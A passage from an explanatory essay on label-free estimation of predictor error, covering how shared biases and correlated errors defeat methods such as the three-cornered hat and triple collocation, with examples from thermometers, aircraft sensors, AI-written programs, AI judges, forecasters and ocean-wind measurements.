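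Corrada-Emmanuel and Schultz call sparsity "an experimental assertion" that no mathematical proof can establish, because it depends on the equipment and the terrain. They leave the requirement that correlations lie between −1 and 1 out of the linear program, and treat a violation as a sign that the method has failed. A shared bias doesn't trigger this check, because it still produces a possible solution.

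### Error-correcting codes and common causes

Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues defend the method by comparing it to error-correcting codes, which computers use to repair corrupted data. The simplest code repeats every bit three times, so 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111. A receiver who gets 010 concludes that the sender meant 0. The sender may have meant 1 and two of the three bits flipped, but in well-made hardware one flip is much more likely than two. They pointed out in 2020 that all codes are ambiguous in this way but still very useful.

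The comparison is mathematically exact for average errors. Candes and Tao consider a message that someone encodes with a matrix A, after which unknown errors corrupt some of the entries. They multiply the result by another matrix F, chosen so that FA = 0, which removes the message and leaves only the errors. For predictors, the message is the true average, A is a column of ones because every predictor returns a copy, and F takes pairwise differences. Candes and Tao also show that no decoder can guarantee recovery once half of the entries are corrupt, because half could then come from one message and half from another. (Their own limits in practice were lower, at about 17% for codes twice as long as the message and 34% for codes four times as long.)

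No code of this kind can repair a shared bias, because adding the same bias b to every copy turns a correct encoding of one message into a correct encoding of another.

The defence therefore depends on what causes the faults. If each of three sensors has a 1% chance of being faulty and the faults are unrelated, one faulty sensor is 99 times as likely as two, so it makes sense to blame the one that disagrees. But there may also be a 1% chance that a common cause, such as ice, gives two of the sensors the same bias. In that case, when one sensor disagrees with the other two, it will be the working one about a quarter of the time. If the common cause gives all three the same bias, the sensors will not disagree.

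BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), from Germany's air accident investigators, describes such a case on an Airbus A321 that left Bilbao in November 2014. The aircraft had three sensors that measured the angle at which the air meets the wings. During the climb, two of them froze at almost the same angle. The flight computers, which normally use these two, calculated from their readings that the angle was too steep and pushed the nose down. The aircraft was soon losing 4,000 feet a minute.

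The computers also compare each sensor's reading with the mean of all three and reject a sensor that is too far from it. When two sensors agree, the third is twice as far from the mean as they are, so it crosses the threshold first. About a minute after the nose went down, the computers rejected the third sensor, the only one still working. The pilots leveled off but had to keep pulling on the control stick. They first switched off the third sensor's data unit, as technicians on the ground had suggested, but this changed nothing. The technicians then looked at the readings and suspected the other two sensors. Nearly an hour after the trouble began, the crew switched off the data unit for one of them, and the aircraft handled normally again.

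A US Department of Transportation rule requires new software or replacement computers throughout the A320 family because of reports that several of these sensors were blocked at once.

Software engineers have tested the same assumption more systematically in *N-version programming*, where several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the answer that most versions give. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a program to the same specification. The programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

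In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million test cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still helped a lot, reducing average failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. If failures had been independent, the groups would have averaged less than one.

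Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) find something similar in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, which examines programs by twelve AI models on 224 problems. Groups of three programs achieved only 43% of the improvement that independence would have allowed, and groups of five achieved 44%. Groups from a single model achieved less than 30%. Changing the model helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

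Voting removed two thirds of the failures in the experiment by Ron and colleagues, because many faults still occurred in only one program. It can't remove failures that most of the programs share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports 51 items on which all nine AI judges were wrong, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one. More complex statistical models of AI judges may also assume that what the judges share is correct. *CARE* (2026), for example, treats the strongest factor the judges share as true quality.

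### Checking independence without labels

A method that assumes independent errors sometimes returns an impossible estimate, such as a negative mean squared error, which reveals that the assumption is wrong. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) makes this point about classifiers. Grading them against the majority vote always gives plausible accuracies, so users get no warning when the majority is wrong, but a method based on independence can return values that no real accuracy could have.

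Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues propose a more deliberate test in their 2020 paper. Four predictors form four trios, and each predictor belongs to three of them. Solving the three equations for each trio therefore gives three estimates of each predictor's error, which agree if the errors are independent. The researchers ask whether agreement would also show that the errors are independent.

For numerical predictors, the answer follows from the formula above. The estimate for predictor 1 is M_11 − M_12 − M_13 + M_23 from the first trio, and M_11 − M_12 − M_14 + M_24 if predictor 4 replaces predictor 3. These are equal when

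M_14 + M_23 = M_13 + M_24.

Comparing the other trios adds M_12 + M_34 to the chain of equal sums, giving the paper's Theorem 5. Independent errors satisfy these equalities because every term is zero. Errors whose products are all equal also satisfy them, and a shared error makes the products equal. If all the predictors share a bias b, each sum is 2b².

If we add a fourth thermometer, E, with a variance of 16 to the original three, and all four read five degrees too high, every trio gives the same estimates, which are 1, 4, 9 and 16 for A, B, C and E. The true mean squared errors are 26, 29, 34 and 41. The estimates are perfectly consistent under the test even though each is 25 too low.

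The paper's Theorem 6 gives a check that anyone can run on the predictors' outputs, but it can't separate a shared error from no shared error. By this theorem, apart from the case of equal products, the trios agree only if the average of (f_i − f_k)(f_j − f_l) is zero for every choice of four different predictors. This average equals M_ij − M_il − M_jk + M_kl, so it is also zero when the products are equal. The check is therefore Theorem 5 rewritten in terms of observable quantities.

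The predictors can also pass the test when only some of them share an error. Suppose A, B and C share an error with a variance of 25 that varies from morning to morning, and E does not. The three sums are then all 25, and every trio gives consistent estimates of the error variances, which are 1, 4, 9 and 41 for A, B, C and E. The true variances are 26, 29, 34 and 16, so the estimates that pass the test rank E as the least accurate of the four when it is the most accurate.

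The test catches some violations of independence. If A and B share an error that C and E lack, one sum is 25 and the other two are zero, so the trios disagree. More generally, the test detects a shared error if at least two predictors have it and at least two don't, provided the scatter is otherwise independent. Passing the test shows only that independent errors could have produced the disagreements.

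Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues call the case of equal products "an unlikely balance point" and conclude that their tests can confirm independence without the correct answers. Exact equality would be a coincidence if each pair of predictors had its own separate reason to err together, but a common cause contributes the same quantity to every product, so no coincidence is needed. The test can also mislead when the products are only nearly equal. If they ranged from 24 to 26, two trios could differ by at most 4 in their estimates for the same thermometer, while each estimate would be too low by between 22 and 28.

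For yes-or-no classifiers, the 2020 paper leaves open whether agreement between trios implies that the classifiers' errors are independent. It reports an experiment in which the errors were nearly unrelated and the trios agreed to within about one percentage point. This result supports only the inference from independence to agreement, which was never in doubt.

In the later paper *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) drops the independence assumption and asks only which scores are logically possible. In one example, GPT-4 and the researchers who built the benchmark each graded 25 comparisons between two AI models' answers as a win for either model or a tie. The researchers called ten ties and GPT-4 only three. Using only each grader's totals for the three categories, Corrada-Emmanuel shows that, whatever the correct grades were,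 at least one grader was right on no more than about 46% of the items in at least one category. Disagreement can therefore prove that at least one grader falls short of a required standard, while complete agreement cannot prove this.

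## Which decisions precision alone can support

On the fourth morning thermometer B read 15 degrees and thermometer C read 20, so at least one of them was off by 2.5 degrees or more, whatever the true temperature was. The inequality for root mean squared errors also holds for a single item, because the sizes of the two errors must add up to at least the difference between the outputs. The larger error is therefore at least half that difference.

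The same argument works for average errors, so if two predictors differ by three degrees on average, at least one has a bias of 1.5 degrees or more.

Someone who needs both thermometers to be right to within two degrees can reject the pair after that one morning, but can't tell which one to replace. Close agreement would not justify accepting the pair, because both could share an error of any size.

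For more than two predictors there is an exact equation, which Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, applied to groups of neural networks. Let f̄(x) be the average of the n outputs for item x. Each predictor's error then has two parts:

f_i − y = (f_i − f̄) + (f̄ − y).

Now square both sides and average over the predictors. The cross term vanishes because the deviations from f̄ add up to zero, which leaves

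(1/n) Σ (f_i − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + (1/n) Σ (f_i − f̄)².

The predictors' average squared error equals the squared error of their average prediction plus their spread. Only the spread can be computed without labels. For the three thermometers, the spread averaged over the four mornings is the sum of their disagreements divided by n², which is 28/9 or about 3.1. Their mean squared errors must therefore average at least 3.1. They average 4.7 in the shade and 8.7 in the sun. Subtracting the spread leaves 1.6 and 5.6, which are the mean squared errors of the average reading.

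We can use this equation to make one decision without assuming anything about how the predictors err. If we don't know which thermometer is best, we can pick one at random or average all three. Averaging lowers the expected squared error by exactly the spread, 3.1, both in the shade and in the sun. Averaging may still be worse than using the best thermometer, since A alone has a mean squared error of 1 in the shade.

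The equation also shows that, for a given average individual error, more spread means the average is closer to the truth, because more of the individual error cancels. Disagreement therefore isn't always a reason to distrust an average. With no spread, the average is exactly as wrong as each predictor. Krogh and Vedelsby estimate the error of the average by combining the spread, which they call the "ambiguity", with cross-validation, which tests the networks on labelled examples held back from training.

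### Averaging many predictors

If n predictors have independent scatter, each with variance 4, and share a bias of 1, averaging them divides the variance by n but doesn't change the bias. The true mean squared error of the average is therefore 4/n + 1, while the label-free estimate is 4/n.

| Predictors averaged | Label-free estimate | True mean squared error | Chance that the interval contains the truth |
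|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 93% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 84% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 0.1% |

The interval in the last column extends two standard errors either side of the average, using the label-free estimate, which for a single predictor has to come from comparing it with others. Assuming normally distributed scatter, the interval ought to contain the truth about 95% of the time. But as n grows, it narrows around a value one unit away from the truth, so with a hundred predictors it almost never contains the truth.

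With 16 predictors, the root mean squared error is about 1.1, and no number of predictors can bring it below 1. A user who needs an error of 0.5 would wrongly calculate that 16 predictors are enough, because 4/16 is 0.25 and its square root is 0.5. If the predictors also share an error that varies from item to item, with variance v, the lower limit on the mean squared error rises to b² + v.

The label-free estimate correctly measures how much error averaging removes. Going from one predictor to four lowers the mean squared error by 3 in both columns. A user can therefore use the estimate to decide whether three more predictors are worth adding, but not whether the averaged prediction will be accurate enough to use.

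Label-free estimates can also give the right weights for an average. With any weights that add up to one, a shared bias of b shifts the weighted average by b, so the weights that minimise the variance also minimise the mean squared error. With independent scatter, these weights are proportional to 1/σ_i², which gives 36/49, 9/49 and 4/49 for A, B and C. The weighted average then has a mean squared error of 0.73 in the shade and 4.73 in the sun, compared with 1 and 5 for A alone.

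Weights based on precision are best only if the predictors have the same average error. Corrada-Emmanuel and Schultz want to combine their height maps according to precision, but they warn that this may make the combined map more precise and less accurate. They add that the most precise map in a collection may be the least accurate.

### Choosing one predictor

Ranking predictors by variance, which requires no labels, also ranks them correctly by mean squared error when they all have the same average error. When their average errors differ, whether the ranking is correct can depend on the shared bias b. For example, suppose predictor 1 has a variance of 1 and an average error of b + 2, while predictor 2 has a variance of 4 and an average error of b. Predictor 1 has the lower variance, but it has the lower mean squared error only when b is less than −1/4.

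| b | Mean squared error of predictor 1, 1 + (b + 2)² | Mean squared error of predictor 2, 4 + b² | Better predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| −2 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

Subtracting the second formula from the first gives 4b + 1, so predictor 1 is better whenever b is below −¼. The outputs show that the two predictors differ by 2 on average, but they don't show b.

A third predictor would let us estimate the variances, but it wouldn't help us choose between predictors 1 and 2. Suppose it has independent scatter and an average error of b. If we first subtract each predictor's average from its outputs, the estimated errors of predictors 1 and 2 are 1 and 4, which makes predictor 1 look better. If we don't, the estimates are 5 and 4, which makes predictor 2 look better. Both analyses are reasonable, but they lead to opposite choices, and the correct one depends on b.

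Rough outside knowledge may be enough to choose between the predictors here. Someone who knows only that predictor 2 tends to read high, so that b is positive, can safely choose predictor 2. The ranking is also much less sensitive to b when the relative bias is small. If the two predictors differed by 0.1 on average instead of 2, predictor 1 would be the better choice unless b were about 15 or more, and in many applications a user could rule out a bias that large.

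Removing the relative bias can make a predictor less accurate. If we lower all of predictor 1's outputs by 2, both predictors have an average error of b, and predictor 1 is better for every b. But if b is −2, predictor 1 had no bias before the adjustment, and the adjustment raises its mean squared error from 1 to 5. Corrada-Emmanuel and Schultz acknowledge this risk in their own procedure for removing each map's bias relative to the collection. They write that it "may very well increase the inaccuracy" of the combined map while making it more precise.

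### Is accuracy cheap to fix?

Corrada-Emmanuel and Schultz accept the risk of missing a shared bias because they think accuracy is much easier to repair than precision. In their ICML paper, they argue that accuracy can be repaired with a global transformation, which has only a few parameters that a user can work out from the known positions of at most three points. Precision errors differ from place to place, so correcting them takes measurements across the whole scene.

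The count is right for the transformations they consider. Shifting a three-dimensional model takes three numbers, rotating it takes three more and resizing it takes one, which makes seven. Three known points provide nine coordinates, which are enough as long as the points don't lie on one line. There are far more local errors, since the desert maps in their experiment had 940,010 usable points, each with its own height error.

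Besides the zeroing screw on a precision scale, Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues give an example about classifiers. If we know that a classifier is right either 1% or 99% of the time, one labelled item is almost enough to tell us which. If we know nothing about its accuracy, estimating it to within five percentage points can take nearly 400 labelled items.

Precision alone works well for tasks that need only shape or differences. Corrada-Emmanuel and Schultz mention identifying species by their shape, for which the position and absolute size of the object hardly matter. Similarly, thermometers with a constant bias are as good as unbiased ones for measuring how much warmer today is than yesterday, or for finding the coldest morning of the week. Measuring differences correctly does require the bias to be constant. If every thermometer reads ten per cent too high, a rise of 10 degrees appears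 as 11, although the order of the mornings is still right.

They also suggest tuning a map-making program by keeping the settings that reduce its estimated precision error. They concede that this may increase the accuracy error, but consider that irrelevant for many tasks. The danger is greater than they acknowledge, because tuning can reduce disagreement by making all the outputs less sensitive to the truth. Three thermometers stuck at 17.5 degrees would all have estimated errors of zero, because their readings would never differ. With true temperatures of 15, 18, 20 and 17, each would have a mean squared error of 3.25, more than three times that of thermometer A in the shade.

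Smoothing a height map has a similar but milder effect, since it removes real peaks along with noise. If smoothing lowers the same peak by a metre in every map, the differences between the maps don't show the error. This error distorts the object's shape, so it matters even to a user who doesn't care where the object is.

The zeroing screw works because an empty pan should read zero and the offset is the same whether the pan is empty or full. The empty pan is in effect a labelled item that takes no work to label. Melting ice, at zero degrees Celsius, is a similar reference for thermometers. But an ice bath would not reveal the two degrees that the sunny wall adds, because the thermometers have to come off the wall to go into the ice. A reference can correct an error only if the error is present during the comparison. Even then, the number of reference measurements needed depends on how much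 the readings scatter.

Errors that vary are harder to fix. Suppose the wall adds two degrees on sunny mornings and nothing on cloudy ones, and half the mornings are sunny. This adds 2 to each thermometer's mean squared error. The best constant correction is to subtract one degree, which leaves the readings off by one degree every morning and reduces the added error from 2 to 1. Someone who calibrated the thermometers on a sunny morning would subtract two degrees instead. That would correct the sunny readings but make the cloudy ones two degrees too low, so the mean squared error would be the same as with no correction.

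Decisions that depend on an absolute threshold need the bias removed first. A gardener who covers the plants when the thermometers read below zero will lose them on a night of −1 if all the thermometers read two degrees too high. Corrada-Emmanuel and Schultz exclude tasks that require locating an object accurately. They note that satellite positioning and orientation sensors can give a reasonable guarantee of accuracy, but their method is unaffected by errors in those sensors, so it can't check them.

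### Forecasters who share a surprise

Economic forecasters have no correct value to check against when they make a forecast, because it doesn't exist yet. The European Central Bank has surveyed professional forecasters every quarter since 1999, with an average of 58 taking part. Allayioti, Arioli and colleagues report in *A look back at 25 years of the ECB SPF* (2024) that the average forecast of euro-area inflation two years ahead was 1.45% from 2020 to 2023, while actual inflation averaged 6.65%. The average forecast was too low every time, by an average of 5.19 percentage points. One year ahead, it was too low by an average of 3.04 points.

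Forecasters could not have derived a useful correction from past outcomes. Between 1999 and 2019, the average error was 0.08 points one year ahead and −0.07 points two years ahead, so correcting for these averages would have changed the forecasts by less than a tenth of a point. The pandemic and the war in Ukraine then caused much larger errors, which most forecasters shared.

The survey also shows how forecasters come to make the same mistakes. They report their assumptions about oil prices, interest rates, the exchange rate and wages. Most base their oil prices on the futures market, for example, and overall they disagree relatively little about these assumptions. Yet according to Allayioti and colleagues, errors in the assumptions account for about 80% of the errors in inflation forecasts one year ahead.

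A shock that no forecaster anticipates is a shared error, so its variance v adds to the uncertainty of each forecast but not to the disagreement between forecasters. Economists have often used disagreement to measure uncertainty anyway, because they lacked a more direct measure. Lahiri and Sheng suggested in 2010 that disagreement and uncertainty are more closely linked when the economy is less volatile. We would expect this, since v is then a smaller part of the total uncertainty.

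Some surveys ask forecasters to assign probabilities to ranges of outcomes as well as to give a single number, so researchers can compare the width of each forecaster's distribution with the disagreement between forecasters. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2022) review the results in *Surveys of Professionals*. The US evidence is mixed. An early study found a modest positive relationship, a later one found a clearer relationship but drew criticism for its statistical methods, and another found almost none. Lahiri and Sheng found some support for their suggestion in the same survey.

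Surveys by the Bank of England and the European Central Bank gave little support for using disagreement as a substitute for uncertainty. A later British study found a strong correlation between the two after adding the years of the global financial crisis, but most of it came from the start of the crisis.

Work on the euro area has been fairly consistent. Glas (2020), in *Five dimensions of the uncertainty–disagreement linkage*, found disagreement to be "generally a poor proxy for uncertainty" between 1999 and 2018, although the strength of the link depended on the variable, the forecast horizon and the measure of disagreement. Rich and Tracy (2018), in *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, found a relationship too weak to matter economically. It stayed weak when the volatility of the economy changed, which counts against the idea that disagreement becomes a good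 measure of uncertainty in calm periods.

Part of the US result may come from the questionnaire. In 2014 the US survey cut the width of the inflation ranges it offers from one percentage point to half a point. Knueppel and Pavlova find that measured uncertainty shifted significantly then, although true uncertainty stayed almost the same. They also find that earlier research typically ignores such breaks. The survey had also changed the widths in 1981 and 1992, so the problem could affect the older studies too.

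These tests compare disagreement with the uncertainty that forecasters report, not with their actual errors. A forecaster who knows that an oil shock could surprise everyone can give the same central forecast as the others but a wide range around it. The reported ranges can therefore contain information about shared errors that the central forecasts lack. In the euro area, however, the ranges have been too narrow. Allayioti and colleagues note that outcomes fall too often in the tails of the forecasters' distributions.

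## Simulations in which the true errors are known

Meteorologists never learn the exact humidity of the air five kilometres above an island, so researchers test label-free methods for such quantities on simulated data. They choose the true values, add errors of known size, apply the method to the resulting outputs alone, and compare its estimates with the errors they added.

Simulations have mostly tested two methods. The *three-cornered hat* is the solution for three predictors with independent errors, applied to instruments such as atomic clocks. *Triple collocation* also estimates a bias and a scale factor for each system, relative to one system used as the reference.

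### Simulated clocks

Gray and Allan tested the three-cornered hat, which they called "triangulation", on eight simulated clocks. Seven behaved like ordinary cesium clocks, and the eighth was about ten times as stable from day to day. They knew how each clock compared with a perfect one. They then estimated the best clock's stability using only the time differences between pairs of clocks, and averaged the results from the 21 trios that included it. The average was very close to the clock's true stability, even though all the other clocks were less stable.

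They also tried the method on a group of real cesium clocks and a hydrogen maser, another kind of atomic clock. The noise they calculated for the maser and for the combined cesium clocks added up to nearly the noise they measured between the two. This is a weaker test, because noise common to all the clocks would cancel out of both the calculated and the measured noise.

Gray and Allan measured a clock's stability by how much its frequency changed from one measurement to the next. Constant bias doesn't affect this measure, so a clock that runs fast by the same amount every day counts as perfectly stable. They considered the need for independent noise "not a serious limitation", since anyone who cares about a clock's stability will probably have isolated it from other clocks, but weather instruments are harder to isolate.

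### Triple collocation and its reference

Two noisy instruments can seem biased relative to each other when neither is. Suppose a wind component averages zero and varies with a standard deviation of 5 metres per second, and a buoy measures it with errors that have a standard deviation of 2. When the buoy reports an unusually strong wind, part of the excess is probably error, so a second instrument with no bias will read, on average, only 25/29 (86%) of the buoy's value. Stoffelen (1998), in *Scatterometry*, calls such effects "pseudobiases" and shows that comparing three systems at the same place and time can avoid them.

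A textbook account by Vogelzang and Stoffelen (2012), in *Triple collocation*, writes the three outputs as

x = t + ε_x

y = a_y(t + ε_y) + b_y

z = a_z(t + ε_z) + b_z

where t is the true value, the ε's are random errors that average zero, the a's are scale factors and the b's are biases. System x is the reference. It has random errors like the others, but its scale factor is one and its bias is zero by assumption.

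If the random errors are unrelated to one another and to t, the covariances between the outputs determine everything else. Writing C_xy for the covariance of x and y, the solution includes

a_y = C_yz/C_xz

b_y = (average of y) − a_y × (average of x)

σ_x² = C_xx − C_xy C_xz/C_yz.

The last fraction is the estimated variance of the true values, and whatever variance remains in x is its error.

The formula for b_y measures the bias of y against the average of x. If thermometer A on the sunny wall is the reference and all scale factors equal one, B and C have an estimated bias of zero, although both read two degrees too high.

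Stoffelen applied the method to a month of ocean winds from buoys, a weather forecast model and a scatterometer, which is a satellite radar that infers wind from the roughness of the sea. With the buoys as the reference, the scatterometer read about 4% too low and the model about 6% too high. The buoys had the largest random errors of the three, but the method only requires the reference to be right on average. If Stoffelen had used the model as the reference with the same data, the buoys would have appeared to read about 6% too low and the scatterometer about 9% too low.

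### When two of three data sets share an error

Rieckh and Anthes (2018), in *Evaluating two methods of estimating error variances using simulated data sets*, started with 1,460 profiles of humidity at different heights above a Japanese island, four for each day of 2007. They took the profiles from a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather from a forecast model and observations. Mistakes in the reanalysis didn't matter, because they defined the profiles as the truth in their simulation.

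Rieckh and Anthes made three data sets, X, Y and Z, by adding random errors with a standard deviation of 10% of the average humidity near the ground, rising to 44% at high altitude. The errors of X and Y were independent. Each error in Z was a blend of the error in X and a new random error, so they could set the correlation between the errors of X and Z by changing the proportions. They then applied the three-cornered hat as if all the errors were independent. The table shows how far the estimated standard deviations were from the true ones.

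| Correlation between the errors of X and Z | X | Z | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −9% | −12% | +8% |
| 0.5 | −18% | −37% | +14.5% |

The second row fits the paper's own formulas at a correlation of about 0.45. At exactly 0.5, they give −20%, −44% and +17%.

As the formula for three predictors implies, the method underestimates the error variances of X and Z, which share an error, and overestimates that of the independent data set. It subtracts the same amount from X and Z, but the effect is proportionally larger for Z, whose variance is smaller because it blends two independent errors that partly cancel. At a correlation of 0.71, the estimated variance of Z reaches zero, and beyond that it is negative.

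Rieckh and Anthes conclude that the estimates should be accurate to within roughly 10% when correlations are 0.2 or lower and the sample is large. With only 146 profiles, the estimates were much noisier.

Y's errors were independent in every run, so these experiments do not include an error common to all three data sets. The formula for three predictors shows that if their errors have equal variances and every pair has a correlation of 0.2, each estimated standard deviation is 11% too low. If the correlation is 0.5, each is 29% too low. The estimates do not reveal this problem because they stay equal to one another and never become negative.

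### Biases in the simulated data

Rieckh and Anthes then removed the correlation and added a bias of 10% to Z alone. The three-cornered hat still gave good estimates for all three data sets, and they concluded that such a bias has a minimal effect on the method. This is the favourable case in which only one predictor is biased, as with thermometer A earlier.

They also give a formula for biases in all three data sets, equivalent to the earlier product of relative biases, but they never simulated the case in which all three biases are the same. Adding a 10% bias to all three data sets would have changed the true errors but not the estimates. Near the ground, where the scatter is 10%, the root mean squared error would have been 14%, while the estimate would have stayed at 10%. At high altitude, where the scatter is 44%, the same bias would hardly have changed the root mean squared error.

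The paper compares the three-cornered hat with a "two-cornered hat", which needs only two data sets. It estimates the error variance of X as the average of X² minus the average of XZ. Both averages contain the square of the true value, so the estimate is a small difference between two large numbers. In the simulation, the 10% bias in Z ruined the estimate. *Some additional remarks* (Vogelzang, 2018), a comment on the draft, gives an example with a variance of 40 and a covariance of 39, which makes the error variance 1. Scaling one data set up by 1% changes the estimate to 1.41. Despite this sensitivity, the method misses a shared bias, because its bias terms also cancel when both data sets are off by the same amount.

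Rieckh and Anthes later added realistic biases to two of the simulated data sets, but only to test the two-cornered hat. They took these biases from the average differences between real observations and the reanalysis, treating the reanalysis as the truth, so any bias the two shared was left out of the simulation.

*Second review of "Evaluating two methods of estimating error variances"* (2018) recommended telling readers that both methods assume "well intercalibrated" data sets. The published abstract mentions only uncorrelated errors as a key assumption. The referee's wording would have warned readers about biases between data sets, but not about a bias they all share.

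### A simulator for ocean winds

Balasubramaniam and Ruf (2025), in *The Impact on Triple/N-Way Collocation-Based Validation of Remote Sensing Products*, built a simulator for triple collocation. It generates 100,000 true wind speeds and three sets of measurements with chosen biases, scale factors, random errors and correlations. For each setting they ran the method 1,000 times and averaged the results.

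The shape of the distribution of true winds had little effect on the estimated errors, which were within about 0.1% of the true ones for five different distributions. Random noise of up to 5 metres per second in the reference also had a negligible effect on the accuracy of the estimates.

A bias in the reference of up to 10 metres per second had the same effect, although ocean winds are typically around 7 metres per second. Balasubramaniam and Ruf conclude that a reference with a significant bias can still be used effectively. This is true for estimating random errors, since adding a constant to a system's outputs doesn't change any covariance.

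The estimated biases, however, do change when the reference is biased. In the simulation, system 2 had a scale factor of 0.83 and a bias of +1.57. If the reference reads 10 metres per second too high, the formula for b_y gives system 2 an estimated bias of 1.57 − 0.83 × 10, or about −6.7.

Balasubramaniam and Ruf report that when the reference reads 20% too high or too low, the estimated errors are off by about 20% in the same direction. They describe this as a change in the error variance, but a 20% scale error changes the standard deviation by 20% and the variance by +44% or −36%. All three estimates change by the same percentage, so comparing them doesn't reveal the scale error.

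Correlated errors distorted the estimates most. In one example, the reference was perfect and the other two systems had random errors of 5 and 2 metres per second. A correlation of only 10% between those errors changed their estimates to 4.37 and 1.54, and produced an estimated error of 0.94 for the perfect reference.

In another experiment, the two systems other than the reference had errors of 1.39 and 0.44. The method broke down when the correlation between these errors passed about 0.3, and Balasubramaniam and Ruf advise against using it above 0.3 to 0.5. But the limit depends on the sizes of the errors. The method breaks down when the estimated variance of the better system reaches zero. This happens when the covariance equals that system's true variance, or equivalently when the correlation equals the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, which here is 0.44/1.39, or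 0.32. The same rule gives the limit of 0.71 for Rieckh and Anthes's data and would give a limit of 1 for two equally noisy systems, though the estimates can be badly wrong at correlations well below the limit.

Correlation with the reference seemed much safer, changing the estimates by less than 5% even when it was 100%. The algebra suggests this was because the simulated reference had very little noise, since a covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. If the reference error were 0.82 metres per second, a correlation of 10% between the reference and system 2 would make the estimate for system 3 more than a quarter too high.

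### What counts as the truth

A referee of Rieckh and Anthes's paper objected that the "true" signal in these methods is only the signal the systems share. Vogelzang and Stoffelen define t similarly, as "the common part of the signal".

The equations support the referee. For any two systems i and j, Balasubramaniam and Ruf write the covariance of the outputs as

C_ij = a_i a_j (T + e_ij),

where T is the variance of the true values and e_ij is the covariance of the two errors. If all the systems share an error of variance v that is unrelated to the truth, every e_ij equals v. The equations then contain T and v only as the sum T + v, so the method adds the shared error to the truth and leaves it out of every system's error.

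A fourth system adds equations but doesn't separate T from v. Vogelzang and Stoffelen's *Quadruple Collocation Analysis of In-Situ, Scatterometer, and NWP Winds* extends the method to any number of systems. Four systems give six covariance equations, and solving for T and the three unknown scale factors takes four of them. Of the 15 ways to choose those four, 12 have a solution. The remaining two equations can be used to detect correlated errors in particular pairs, but if all the errors share v, all six equations contain the same sum of T and v.

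The choice of truth also matters when the systems resolve different amounts of detail. A buoy measures wind at one point, Stoffelen's scatterometer averaged it over about 50 kilometres, and a forecast model is usually coarser still. Some variations in the wind therefore appear in the buoy and scatterometer data but not in the model. Vogelzang and Stoffelen call the variance of these variations r². If the truth is the wind at the model's resolution, the variations are an error that the buoy and scatterometer share. If the truth is the wind at the scatterometer's resolution, the variations are real and their absence from the model is a model error. Switching from the first definition to the second subtracts r² from the error variances of the buoy and scatterometer and adds it to the model's. The measurements are the same under both definitions, and r² must be estimated separately.

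This choice can change the ranking. Stoffelen allowed for the difference in resolution and found the forecast model to be the most accurate of the three systems. Vogelzang, who used data from January 2015 and did not allow for the difference, found the model to be the least accurate. The instruments and the model had also changed by then, so resolution may not explain the whole reversal. Resolution mattered less in *The three-cornered hat method for estimating error variances* (2021), which simulated differences in vertical resolution between atmospheric data sets and found that the resulting errors were generally small compared with the random ones.

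### Correlations in real wind data

The simulations show how much a given correlation distorts the estimates, but users still need to know the correlation in their own data. Balasubramaniam and Ruf collected about two million matched measurements of ocean wind from four sources: ASCAT, a scatterometer; GMI, which measures microwaves emitted by the sea; CYGNSS, which uses reflected satellite-navigation signals; and ERA5, a reanalysis.

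These sources are not independent, because ERA5 uses winds from ASCAT and GMI, and the CYGNSS wind product was calibrated with ERA5. Triple collocation gave the following error standard deviations, in metres per second.

| Systems compared | ERA5 | CYGNSS | ASCAT | GMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5, CYGNSS, ASCAT | 0.75 | 1.44 | 0.43 | – |
| ERA5, CYGNSS, GMI | 0.89 | 1.32 | – | 0.45 |
| ASCAT, CYGNSS, GMI | – | 1.40 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
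| ERA5, ASCAT, GMI | 0.81 | – | 0.30 | 0.59 |

ASCAT's estimated error is almost twice as large in one trio as in another. It is much lower than GMI's when ERA5 is the third system, and much higher when CYGNSS is. With two million measurements, chance is unlikely to explain these differences, so at least some of the errors are probably correlated.

Ignoring small differences in scale, the estimates are consistent with one another if the error covariance of ERA5 and ASCAT plus that of CYGNSS and GMI is about 0.25 m²/s² larger than the sum for ERA5 and GMI plus CYGNSS and ASCAT. ERA5 could have inherited errors from ASCAT, which would explain the difference, but the table can't show which covariance is responsible.

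Balasubramaniam and Ruf also tried to measure the correlations directly. They subtracted ERA5 from each satellite's winds, treated the differences as errors, and found a particularly strong correlation between ASCAT and GMI. They suggest that this may be partly because ERA5 uses data from both satellites. But subtracting ERA5 puts its own error into both differences. With the average estimates from the table, this alone would produce a correlation of about 0.77, even if all the errors were independent. If ASCAT is the reference instead, the same calculation gives only 0.33 for ERA5 and GMI, because ASCAT's own error is smaller. Balasubramaniam and Ruf found that the correlations changed with the reference.

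They propose using the simulator to correct estimates from real data, but the user must first enter a correlation. For the systems with errors of 1.39 and 0.44, the estimate of the 0.44 error would be about 0.36 if the correlation were 10% and about 0.10 if it were 30%. The correct multiplier would therefore be 1.2 at 10% and more than 4 at 30%.

Another option is to leave out a system known to depend on the others. *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields* (2026) compares winds from satellite images with those from weather balloons and an existing satellite product. It excludes ERA5 from the triple collocation because ERA5 uses both the balloon data and the existing product, which makes ERA5's apparent error "collapse" towards zero. This happens because the formula for three predictors subtracts ERA5's error covariance with each of the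 other two systems. Leaving ERA5 out removes only a dependence that the researchers already knew about.

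## Terrain maps, drone surveys and election polls

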